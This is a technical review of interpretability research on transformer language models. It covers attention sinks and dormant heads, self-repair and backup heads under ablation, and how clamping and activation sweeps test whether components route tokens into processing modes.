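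### Why a silent head attends to the first token

A head can be dormant without a sink if it has another way of writing nothing. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that there is no other way in a similar task for models with one layer of softmax attention, the standard kind in which the weights sum to one. The task is to output the average of the preceding tokens at one trigger position and zero everywhere else. If such a model's worst error is small enough, then with high probability it puts nearly all its attention on the first token at every position except the trigger.

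The proof shows that if much of a head's attention falls on ordinary tokens when its output should be zero, the value vectors of those tokens must be close to zero. The head then can't output their content when the trigger arrives. Ran-Milo also constructed a model with ReLU attention, whose weights needn't sum to one, that solves the task with no attention on the first token. For models with several layers, he proved only that at least one layer must form a sink at some position.

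The theorem doesn't carry over directly to Bigram-Backcopy. In the simplified model of Guo and colleagues, the start token's value can cancel the contributions of the other characters even without a large attention score, if every text contains the same mix of characters. Their trained models still developed strong sinks. When they removed the start token from the training data, the first position stopped being a sink, and triggers and delimiters seemed to become sinks instead.

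### Zero as a natural state

A dormant head is one of the few components for which zero is close to a value the model produces by itself. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, make this precise by splitting a head's output into the sink's part and everything else:

$$o = s\,v_{\text{sink}} + (1-s)\sum_{j\neq\text{sink}} \tilde w_j\,v_j$$

Here $s$ is the attention on the sink, $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$, and the $\tilde w_j$ are the head's other attention weights, rescaled to sum to one. Since $v_{\text{sink}}$ is nearly zero, the factor $1-s$ works as a gate. A head with 99% of its attention on the sink writes about 1% of what it would write with the gate fully open, so zero ablation removes only that 1%.

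Measurements in trained models agree with this account. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) found that in a replication of GPT-2 Medium, the median head's output from the first token is 19.4 times smaller than its average output from other tokens. Fu and colleagues set the first token's value vector to zero and report a negligible loss of performance. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, a learned number in the attention formula takes over the sink's role. It has no value vector, so attention assigned to it adds nothing to the head's output.

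The objection that zero ablation creates an off-distribution state is therefore weaker for these heads than for massive activations, where the first token never naturally has a value near zero. Zero is far from the head's usual output on tokens where it is active, but later layers regularly receive near-zero output from it on other tokens. Ablation is unnatural because it pairs that output with a token on which the head is normally active. This may be why copying became worse than guessing in the Bigram-Backcopy model. During training, the MLP's output after a trigger never had to produce a sensible prediction without the head's contribution.

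A head with a sink pattern may still be active, however. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ranks heads by how much ablating each one changes the probability of the correct token. Many of the top heads, especially early in training, attend to the first token from every position, possibly because the first token's value vector is not yet small. In OLMo-7B, an open model, Guo and colleagues found that attention to the sink tokens rose rapidly at the start of training, while the value vectors of those tokens shrank mainly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Before the value vectors shrank, a head could attend to a sink and still write something that later layers use.

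### Active and dormant heads in trained models

Guo and colleagues found that head 25 of layer 16 in Llama 2-7B is active on GitHub code and dormant on Wikipedia, and that zeroing it has matching effects on loss. Not every head in the layer becomes more active on code. Head 28 is more active on Wikipedia than on GitHub, and head 20 is sometimes active and sometimes dormant but shows no difference between the two sources.

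This contrast is between domains, so the average over code could come from a moderate effect on every token or a large effect on a few. If ablating the head raised the loss by 1 nat on 5% of code tokens and had no effect on the others, the average rise would be 0.05 nats, the same as if the loss rose by 0.05 nats on every token. A better test of token-specific routing would compare the effect on tokens that occur in both domains, such as brackets and common English words, and treat prose comments inside code as a separate class. Guo and colleagues chose this head because its behaviour was easy to interpret, so it illustrates such heads but doesn't provide an estimate of how common they are.

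*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that fits the token-level claim better. The head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. In the paper's example, the start token has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe the largest. The paper compares this head to the one in the Bigram-Backcopy task. But its evidence, the attention pattern and the sizes of the value vectors, shows only that the head's activity differs, not that the model needs it. Zeroing the head and comparing the loss after apostrophes with the loss after other punctuation would test that.

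A larger study suggests that attention to the first token is often a poor guide to which heads are dormant. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored every head in 14 models in 12 ways, including by its attention to the first token and by the average size of its output. For each input, they zeroed the heads that a score marked as inactive and measured accuracy on MMLU. The table gives the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

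| Model | Chosen by first-token attention | Chosen by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The right-hand column has some advantage because it takes the best of several scores. But the difference is unlikely to be mostly luck, because one score, a head's average output size relative to other heads in its layer, came first in 8 of the 14 models and in the top three in 13. A head can produce very little output by spreading its attention over several tokens with small value vectors, which a measure of first-token attention misses.

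A further explanation for the OLMo result is that many of the heads selected by their average attention to the first token can't have been using it as a sink in the usual sense. To mark 15% of the model's heads as inactive on MMLU, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to set the threshold at just 7.7%, so most heads gave the first token less attention than that.

These results support the claim that a head with a small output can often be removed on that input. They are weaker evidence about individual tokens, because the best score averages over the whole input and MMLU accuracy depends only on the final answer. A head that matters only after apostrophes could be active on so few tokens that its average score is low, and removing it might not change any answers.

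Fu and colleagues measure the gate separately for each token, which is the right starting point for a claim about routing. They compare each head to an expert in a mixture-of-experts model, with $1-s$ as the router's weight. But they also report that the same small set of heads contributes most while the others stay largely inactive, and they base this on each head's gate averaged over all tokens. An average of 0.1 could mean that the head is 10% open on every token, in which case it routes nothing, or that it is fully open on one token in ten. The distribution of the gate within each token class would distinguish these two cases.

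### Neurons that deactivate heads

If a head moves between active and dormant states, something has to raise or lower its attention to the first token. Gurnee and colleagues looked for individual MLP neurons that do this. A head scores the first token by multiplying the current token's query vector by the first token's key vector. The query is $W_Q r$, where $r$ is the current token's vector and $W_Q$ is a matrix belonging to the head. A neuron with activation $a$ and output vector $v$ adds $a\,v$ to $r$, so, ignoring normalization, it changes the score by

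$$a\,v^{\top} W_Q^{\top} k_{\text{first}}$$

where $k_{\text{first}}$ is the key vector of the first token. If the product after $a$ is positive, a higher activation sends more attention to the first token and makes the head's output smaller. Suppose a head gives the first token half its attention, and a neuron raises that token's score by 2 (after the head's usual scaling) without changing the others. The first token's share rises to 88%, and the part of the output that comes from other tokens falls to about a quarter of its previous size.

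Gurnee and colleagues used the product to find candidates and then tested them by ablation. For head 0 of layer 5 in their GPT-2 Medium replication, the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 was neuron 3594. They removed this neuron's contribution only from that head's input, and only at the current token. They sampled tokens from the second half of each context to avoid odd results from short contexts. Removing a positive activation reduced the head's attention to the first token and increased the size of its output. They give five more examples of neurons that activate or deactivate heads.

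This comes closer to showing a switch than a rise in loss would, because the outcome measured is the head's own state. The altered value is also fairly natural, since a GELU neuron that is off has an activation near zero. Stronger activations increased the head's attention to the first token, so the neuron appears to adjust the head's activity by degrees instead of switching it between two states.

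The experiment doesn't establish on which tokens the neuron is needed. To establish that, a researcher would have to show that the neuron fires on a class of tokens defined by the text, that removing it changes the head's state on those tokens, and that this change affects the predictions there. Restricting the ablation to one head's input isolates the neuron's influence on that head, but the neuron also writes to the residual stream, which every later component reads, so its effect on the model's loss could come mainly through other components.

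## Can other components hide a necessary one?

Yes. Later components can make up much of what a model loses when a researcher ablates an earlier one, so a component may look dispensable even though it normally does important work. This is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it on the correct next token's logit, its score before conversion into a probability:

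$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the ablation's total effect on the logit, including through changes in later components. DE is the component's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the logit through the residual stream, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is how much the ablation changes DE.

Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 to a token's logit, and after ablation it adds nothing. If the logit falls by only 0.5, self-repair is −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5, so changes elsewhere in the model made up for 1.5 of the 2.0 logits removed. If the logit falls by more than 2.0, self-repair is negative. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage, because later components work worse without the head.

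### Repair, redundancy and a component that does nothing

Self-repair is only one reason an ablation might have little effect. The table shows how much ablating components A and B lowers the correct token's logit in three imaginary models.

| | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both | B's output when A is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair: B makes up for A | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | Changes |
| Redundancy: a later component needs a signal from either A or B | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | Stays the same |
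| A does nothing | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Stays the same |

If A and B are redundant, B already supplies the signal before A is ablated and doesn't change afterward. The self-repair formula then gives zero, because ablating A changes neither the logit nor A's direct effect. So a self-repair score of zero isn't evidence that the model lacks a substitute for A.

Redundant components can also contribute to the answer at the same time. If two heads each add 2.0 logits to the right name, and the model prefers that name by 3.0, ablating either head alone reduces the margin to 1.0 and leaves the answer correct. Each head's effect is therefore visible in the logits but not in accuracy.

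### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first well-documented case came from GPT-2 Small's circuit for completing a sentence with the right name. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output. In the intact model, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's. When they replaced the outputs of all three heads with means over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, this gap shrank by only 5%. They labeled the eight heads with the largest direct effects after the ablation "backup name movers". Four of these already behaved much like name movers in the intact model.

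Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training had led the model to develop backup components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, then found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They resample-ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated a middle layer, changes in later layers restored about 70% of what the model's top token had lost in its logit. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower that token's logit but lowered it less after the ablation.

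Both studies used narrow tasks, and McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated each head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text from its training data, replacing the head's activations with ones from unrelated text. Repair was common, especially in later layers, but incomplete on average. It also varied so much from token to token that a head's average repair is a poor guide to what happens on any one token. For some heads, the direct effect hardly predicted the change in the logit, and on some tokens the ablation improved the model's prediction.

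### What makes up the loss

Some self-repair involves no other component at all. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. If only normalization follows the head, Rushing and Nanda show that

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

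where $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after ablation. Suppose $S/S'$ is 1.02, the correct token's logit is 10 and the head's direct effect was 0.5. The logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so self-repair is 0.19. But if the head had no effect on a rival token with a logit of 9, that token rises to 9.18. The gap between the two tokens falls from 1.0 to 0.51, when without rescaling it would have fallen to 0.50. Rescaling can thus restore a good part of a logit while restoring almost none of the prediction.

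Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling restores around 30% of an ablated head's direct effect on average across many layers. They limited each token's figure to between 0 and 100%, and treat the average as only a rough indication.

Other self-repair comes from neurons that normally erase part of a signal. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to subtract, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the formula gives 0.7 of self-repair. The ablation hides nothing in this case, because the head's net contribution was already 0.3 and its direct effect of 1.0 overstated it.

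A few neurons often account for much of this effect. For one head in Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda found that the strongest repairing neuron restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differ between texts. For a head in Pythia-160M, they took the tokens with the most repair and listed the ten strongest repairing neurons on each. No neuron was listed for more than 16% of these tokens.

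Attention heads can erase signals too. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied two heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the score of a name the model is about to predict. Ablating the name movers made these heads lower the score less, which accounted for 39% of the repair. The backup heads, by contrast, do take over some of the copying, because they attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it and more once the name movers stop.

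Repair can also happen inside a single head, because attention weights must sum to one. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) analyses heads in which several tokens carry similar value vectors. Suppose two tokens with the same value vector each get 45% of the attention and a third token gets 10%. If a researcher blocks one of the pair, the other's share rises to 0.45/0.55, or 82%. The shared value's weight in the output then falls from 90% to 82%, rather than to 45%. Attention sinks may have the same problem. If a head uses both the first token and the first full stop as sinks, blocking the first token could send more attention to the full stop and leave the head dormant.

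### Measurements in newer models

Recent work suggests that much of what looks like a response to damage is present before the damage. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed these neurons' activations in steps, from their normal values to their values on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and measured how much other components contributed at each step.

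Of 81 later components that these neurons could affect, 68 responded reliably, and their responses were close to linear in the strength of the neurons' signal. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the responses at two others fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. For 52 of the 68, the line sloped against the signal, so the component supported the verdict more, or opposed it less, as the signal weakened. A backup that switched on only after a failure would instead stay flat until the signal had weakened past some threshold, and then rise.

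This is good evidence about one task, but it doesn't show how common such opposition is, because Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose output vectors promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. They found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked. That is compatible with the 30% estimate for two reasons. They measured the gap between the "true" and "false" logits rather than a single logit, and swapping one or two neurons to another natural value probably shortens the residual stream less than removing a head does.

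Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found opposition on a larger scale. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer's contribution tends to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Doubling the previous layer's contribution strengthened the opposition. When they removed that contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer's own contribution often pointed in the removed direction instead, most clearly in the earlier layers. GPT-2 lacks this pattern even though it has the best-documented backup heads, so opposition between adjacent layers can't be the only source of self-repair.

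### Did the model learn to repair itself?

The backup heads in GPT-2 partly compensate for an ablation. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the three name movers raised the backups' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68 logits, and the preference for the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the preference by a further 0.57. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not trigger this response, so it is specific to the name movers.

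These results don't show that training produced the backups as a safeguard. A model trained without dropout never loses a component during normal use, so backups would seem to waste capacity. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components and so favors robustness, but they didn't test this.

Rushing and Nanda suggest a simpler explanation, which they call iterative inference. Several heads can do the same job, and each does it only if the residual stream still contains a signal that the job needs doing. Ablating an early head leaves the signal in place, so a later head does the job. This fits their finding that the "backup" heads also move names in ordinary text. It fits less well with their impression that later components don't compensate for the ablation of some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token.

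On balance, self-repair looks more like a by-product of ordinary computation than a safety mechanism. The backups and the opposing components are stable parts of the trained model, but their behaviour looks like repair only under ablation. Rescaling is more clearly a product of the method, because its size depends on the value the researcher substitutes for the original activation.

### The replacement value changes the measured repair

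Rushing and Nanda compared the three usual ablation methods on one head in Pythia-160M, using the tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. Ablation reduced the normalization divisor on 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with means and 100% with zeros, but for one head in GPT-2 Small, all three methods changed the divisor by similar amounts. For a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing to that logit.

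The replacement value also determines how much of a signal the ablation removes, and the amount can differ between classes. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on true statements and −1 on false ones. Setting it to zero moves it three quarters of the way to the other class's value on true statements, but only one quarter of the way on false ones. If a later component restores 0.8 logits after a full swap and responds in proportion, it restores 0.6 on true statements and 0.2 on false ones. Replacing the activation with the balanced mean, 1, gives 0.4 on both, so the threefold difference comes entirely from the choice of zero.

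Balanced means don't fully solve this because, as Ahmad and colleagues point out, a mean that is neutral on average can be far from neutral for a particular pair of statements. With resampling, the size of the change depends on the choice of donor.

### Repair can create or hide a class difference

If other components compensate for an ablated component more on one class of token than on another, the model can appear to depend on that component more for the second class even when it doesn't. Uneven compensation can also hide a real difference in how much the model depends on the component for each class.

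| Case | Token class | Direct effect | Self-repair | Measured loss in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False difference | Brackets | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| | Words | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Hidden difference | Brackets | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| | Words | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Repair is likely to vary by class because rescaling adds to a logit in proportion to its size. A ratio of 1.02 adds 0.30 to a logit of 15 but only 0.10 to a logit of 5. Classes with different typical logits will therefore show different amounts of repair even if the head does the same for both.

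Opposition between layers also varies by token. In Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues counted the adjacent pairs of layers whose contributions had a cosine similarity below −0.1. They found an average of 12.4 pairs on newlines, 7.6 on the word "sustainability", and zero on the beginning-of-text token. In long documents, the count also rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of context. If ablation releases this opposition, repair should be larger on newlines than on ordinary words and nearly absent on the first token. First tokens would then look unusually dependent on whatever the researcher ablated. This prediction is based on counts from the intact model, which don't measure repair in each token class.

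A routing study should therefore report direct and total effects separately for each class of tokens, and match the classes for position. The study also needs many tokens in each class because repair is so noisy.

### Remedies and their limits

Measuring direct effects avoids repair because it requires only the component's output in the intact model, but it misses everything the component does through later layers. A neuron that switches a head from dormant to active might add nothing directly to any logit, so direct effects are a poor test of switching. They also overstate the importance of a component whose output later layers erase.

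Researchers can get finer control by freezing some later components at their original outputs while ablating an earlier one. Freezing all later components, along with normalization, leaves only the direct effect of the ablation. Freezing only the suspected backups measures how much they compensated, but this needs a control. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, freezing eight random heads after removing the name movers caused an average loss of 0.27 logits, with wide variation. To test for switching, a sensible compromise is to freeze the final normalization and the suspected backups, but not the heads or neurons whose mode the component is supposed to control. Even then, the test combines frozen outputs from the intact model with activations from the ablated one.

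Ablating a group can expose both repair and redundancy. Ablating GPT-2's name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times the combined damage of ablating them separately. But the researcher has to know which components to include, and a larger group isn't always a stronger test. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found that ablating the 26 heads in the name circuit lowered the preference for the right name by 4.75 logits, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. With the circuit ablated, the other 118 heads pushed the output towards the wrong name, although they had supported the right one while the circuit was intact.

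Ablating components in pairs shows more directly whether they depend on each other. If $L$ is the loss in logits, the interaction between A and B is

$$I(A,B) = L(A,B) - L(A) - L(B)$$

In the three imaginary models above, the interaction is 1.5 for self-repair, 2.0 for redundancy and 0 when A does nothing. A positive interaction means that each component matters more when the other is ablated. A negative one often means that the components form a chain, which breaks if either is ablated. The interaction alone can't distinguish self-repair from redundancy, so the researcher also has to check whether B's output changes when A is ablated.

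The same calculation showed that GPT-2's eight backup heads are a mixed group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found almost no interaction between the name movers and three of the four backups that most resemble them. These three seem to add to the answer alongside the name movers instead of replacing them. Another head acts more like a backup, since the effect of ablating it grew from 0.05 to 0.31 logits once the name movers were removed.

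Testing every pair quickly becomes impractical as the number of components grows. GPT-2 Small has 10,296 pairs of heads but about 679 million pairs of neurons. Testing pairs can also miss larger groups, because if any one of three components is enough, ablating two changes nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* needs fewer tests because it removes one chosen group and measures how much the effect of ablating each other component grows. The paper also proves that no score based only on a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can always tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The method still needs a starting group, and the evidence that it works beyond the known backups is modest. Across 12 further tests, its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.12 with the repair measured by freezing.

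A researcher can also reverse the experiment by running the model on an altered prompt and restoring one component's original activation. For one name mover, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that restoring its activation raised the preference for the right name by 2.58 logits, while replacing it in the intact run lowered that preference by only 0.29. But restoration misses heads that work only when other heads are also in their original state.

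Swapping in another input's activation can likewise reveal a component that ablation misses. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs a case in which the answer changes once its score moves by more than 1. Ablating any one of several redundant components moves the score by 0.5, while swapping in its activation from another input moves the score by 1.5, so only the swap changes the answer. This shows that each component can control the answer, but not that any particular one is necessary.

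### Little repair is possible after the last layer

A component can respond to an ablation only if it runs after the ablated component and receives the altered signal. As expected, McGrath and colleagues found little compensation when they ablated very late layers. In GPT-2, the last MLP layer can still respond to an ablation of the last attention heads. In Pythia, attention and MLP run in parallel within each layer, so only the final normalization can respond.

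Neurons in the same MLP layer also compute their activations in parallel, so ablating one can't change the activations of the others. If ablating a neuron in the last MLP layer has no effect, the only self-repair that could be hiding its contribution is the rescaling by the final normalization. The neuron could still be redundant, because other neurons in the layer may already have been making the same contribution.

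## What does clamping show that ablation cannot?

Clamping a component on can show that it is able to start a processing mode on tokens that don't normally use that mode. Ablation rarely shows this, because it usually changes little on tokens where the component is already off. The exception is when the replacement value turns the mode on, as zero does in the special-low coding.

To test whether a component is sufficient to route tokens into a mode, a researcher clamps it on ordinary tokens to the value it takes on tokens that use the mode. The researcher then checks whether later computation on the altered tokens resembles later computation on tokens naturally in the mode. For the first-token mode in a Llama model, an altered token would have massive activations in the usual channels, a small value vector and a large share of the attention from later tokens. A token with all three is in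 the mode for practical purposes, but if the only change is a worse next-token prediction, the clamp may just have damaged the computation.

### Moving a mode from one token to another

The most complete test of this kind used image models. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) studied transformers that treat each patch of an image as a token. A few patches, mostly in plain background, have very large norms and receive a lot of attention, much as first tokens do in language models. In OpenCLIP, an open image model, these outliers appear after the MLP in layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons are consistently very active on them.

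Jiang and colleagues picked the ten neurons with the highest average activation on outlier patches. For each neuron, they copied its highest activation anywhere in the image to a randomly chosen patch and set its activation to zero on every other patch. The large norm and the attention moved from the original outliers to the chosen patch. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect. The intervention turns the mode off where it normally occurs and on where it normally doesn't, using a value that each neuron already reaches in the same image.

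They also moved the outlier onto an extra blank token outside the image. In another image model, DINOv2, a simple classifier given only this token's final vector identified the image's category correctly 84.5% of the time. Its accuracy was the same when given a natural outlier's vector, but 73.3% when given the vector of a patch from the centre of the image. The blank token had therefore taken on the outlier's usual content as well as its size. An image patch with content of its own might not turn into an outlier as fully. Because the clamp covered ten neurons at once, the result also doesn't show that any one of them is sufficient.

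Zeroing the ten neurons everywhere cut OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20%, but moving their activity to the blank token left accuracy at 71.3%, the same as in the untouched model. So accuracy depends on some token having this activity, but hardly on which one. Ablation alone would have shown the drop in accuracy, but not that the activity can be moved to another token.

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, ran a similar swap in a language model. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, and the first layer's MLP turns the vector for position 1 into a signal with massive values in three channels. They swapped this signal between positions 1 and 2 without changing its size, and measured how much tokens in the second half of a text attended to position 1.

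| Intervention | Attention on position 1 | Share of normal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Swap the processed position signals | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Swap the raw position vectors at the same place | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Zero the first token's word vector | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| Stop heads' keys from reading the three massive channels | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Stop heads' keys from reading three random channels | 0.563 | 100% |

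Swapping the raw vectors is a good control because it is the same kind of edit. It barely moves the sink, so the effect depends on the processed signal. The averages cover only attention to position 1. They show that the sink left that position, but the evidence that it moved to position 2 is weaker. The fifth row may explain why Li's clamp on GPT-2's massive channels left the sink in place, since most of the sink remains even when those channels can't affect the heads' keys.

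### Why a changed output is not enough

An intervention can produce the expected answer through a hidden pathway, as in the toy network of Grant and colleagues. They note that some published experiments multiply internal features by as much as 15. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this problem in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" or between "he" and "she", and the interventions were meant to switch the answer. Liu and Chen planted pathways that were inactive on every test prompt but became active when an intervention pushed the model's state past its natural limits. They could turn these pathways off, so they knew which successful switches depended on them.

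Measuring how far the altered state was from natural states didn't identify the false successes. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The false successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones, possibly because a planted pathway lets a small change in the state change the answer.

Checking downstream activity worked better. Liu and Chen repeated each intervention while holding every later MLP neuron within the range it takes on natural prompts with the same answer. If the new answer then lost much of its lead, it had depended on unnatural activity. This check scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges, but 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural.

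In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on out-of-range neurons, which suggests that false successes of this kind were rare. This result is almost no evidence about false successes from unnatural combinations, because the same measure detected at most 2.6% of those when Liu and Chen introduced them deliberately.

A routing study can check whether, after the clamp, later neurons stay within the ranges they have on tokens that are in the mode without a clamp. It should also take the clamp value from recorded activations instead of searching for the value that changes the output most. When Liu and Chen let an optimizer choose the direction of the intervention on the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions worked mainly through the more visible kinds of planted pathway.

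### Sweeping the value of a gating channel

A single clamp value is hard to interpret. If the mode doesn't change, the value may have been too small, and if it does, the value may have been far beyond anything the model produces. It is better to run the same text with many values and plot the state of the mode against the clamped value, marking the component's natural range for each class of token.

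The clamped value at which the mode changes matters as much as the size of the change. If the mode changes at a value between the two classes' natural ranges, the component is probably a switch that the model uses. If it changes only at values outside both ranges, the component can override the mode, but the model doesn't ordinarily change modes that way.

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* reports a sweep of this kind on LLaMA-3.2-1B's gating channel, channel 894 of the input to an early MLP. In the earlier five-token example, its value was 8.8 on the first token and within about 1 of zero on the others. The researchers ran ten ordinary sentences, overwrote the channel's value on the first token only, and measured the average share of attention the first token received in the next block.

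| Value written to channel 894 | Compared with natural values | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8 | The first token's own value | 0.89 |
| 0 | Typical of later tokens | About 0.89 |
| −2.5 | Below the later tokens in the example | About 0.89 |
| −7.5 and lower | Far below any token in the example | About 0.46 |

The change is steep and varies little between sentences, but it doesn't occur where it would if this channel normally switched the sink on and off. Lowering the first token's value to that of a later token leaves the sink intact, and so does setting it to zero. An ablation study would therefore correctly conclude that the sink doesn't need this channel. Clamping the channel to an extreme value shows that it can still shut the sink down.

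The sweep supports the claim that a sufficiently negative value in the channel prevents massive activations. This is weaker than the paper's claim that the channel controls whether they emerge, because the first token's other channels seem to be enough to keep it in the mode. Joshi and colleagues call a component that passes only this kind of intervention test a control handle.

The remaining 0.46 may overstate how much of the sink survived, because the score averages over every token in the sentence, including the first, which can attend only to itself. In a ten-token sentence, attention spread evenly over the visible tokens would give 0.29. Ran-Milo and colleagues avoid this inflation by counting only attention from the second half of the text.

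### How one channel can produce massive activations

The MLPs in Llama models compute each neuron's activation as a product of two weighted sums of the input channels. The first sum passes through a function called SiLU, which returns nearly zero for very negative numbers and nearly the number itself for large positive ones. If $x$ is the value of the gating channel, neuron $j$ has activation

$$a_j(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_j x + b_j)\,(u_j x + d_j)$$

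where $w_j$ and $u_j$ are the channel's weights, and $b_j$ and $d_j$ are the contributions of the token's other channels. When $x$ is large and $w_j$ is positive, the activation is approximately $w_j u_j x^2$, so doubling the channel roughly quadruples the neuron's output. If $w_j$ is negative, a large positive $x$ makes SiLU return almost zero and the neuron stays silent. This is why the sign of the channel matters even though $x^2$ is the same for 10 and −10.

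The paper proves that the whole MLP's output approaches $x^2$ times a fixed vector as $x$ grows. It then computes from the weights which neurons make up that vector. For channel 894, neuron 1417 alone accounts for 99.98% of the sum of squared coefficients. None of the other 2,047 channels depends so completely on one neuron. The output vector of neuron 1417 is concentrated on the channels that show massive activations. In the five other models studied, two or three neurons with very similar output vectors take the place of this single neuron.

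The theorem applies to very large values, where $b_j$ and $d_j$ no longer matter. Their effect at moderate values may be why the sink survives when the channel is zero. Suppose that both sums equal $x + 5$ on the first token, and that the neuron's output is scaled to be 400 at the natural value of 8.8. The largest activations in this model are about 400.

| Channel value $x$ | Each sum, $x+5$ | Neuron's output |
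|---|---|---|
| 8.8 | 13.8 | 400 |
| 0 | 5 | 52 |
| −2.5 | 2.5 | 12 |
| −7.5 | −2.5 | 1 |

Zeroing the channel removes almost 90% of the output, but the remainder may still dominate the token's vector, and normalization then offsets most of the loss before later layers. By −7.5, the SiLU factor is close to zero. The 5 in this example is invented to fit the observed threshold, so the explanation is a guess. Recording neuron 1417's activation at each step of the sweep would test it.

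### The test that is still missing

In the sweep, the researchers only tried to turn the mode off. To turn it on, they filled a vector with random numbers from a heavy-tailed distribution, put the largest one in channel 894 and passed the vector through the MLP by itself. Massive activations appeared in the output, but not when the largest number went into channel 0 or channel 1742 instead.

This is good evidence about the MLP, but it doesn't establish that the channel can switch an ordinary token, because a real token's other channels aren't random. If they contributed −10 to each sum in the example above, raising the gating channel to 8.8 would leave both sums negative and the neuron nearly inactive. The test also stopped at the MLP's output, so it could not show whether later heads would attend to the altered token as a sink.

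In the missing experiment, a researcher would clamp channel 894 to 8.8 on a single word in the middle of a sentence and let the rest of the model run. If the channel is sufficient, massive activations should appear on that word in the usual channels, and later tokens should attend to it much as they attend to the first token. Clamping the channel to 8.8 on the first token should change almost nothing.

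Choosing control channels is harder. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, disturbed the largest channel of a small model and found that training moved it back. It recovered more strongly than a random channel, which suggested that the model regulates its largest channel in particular. They then compared raising that channel alone with raising the 16 largest channels together, matched for their effect on the vector's overall size. Training removed 73% of the excess in one case and 71% in the other, compared with about 20% for a small random channel, so the stronger recovery came from size.

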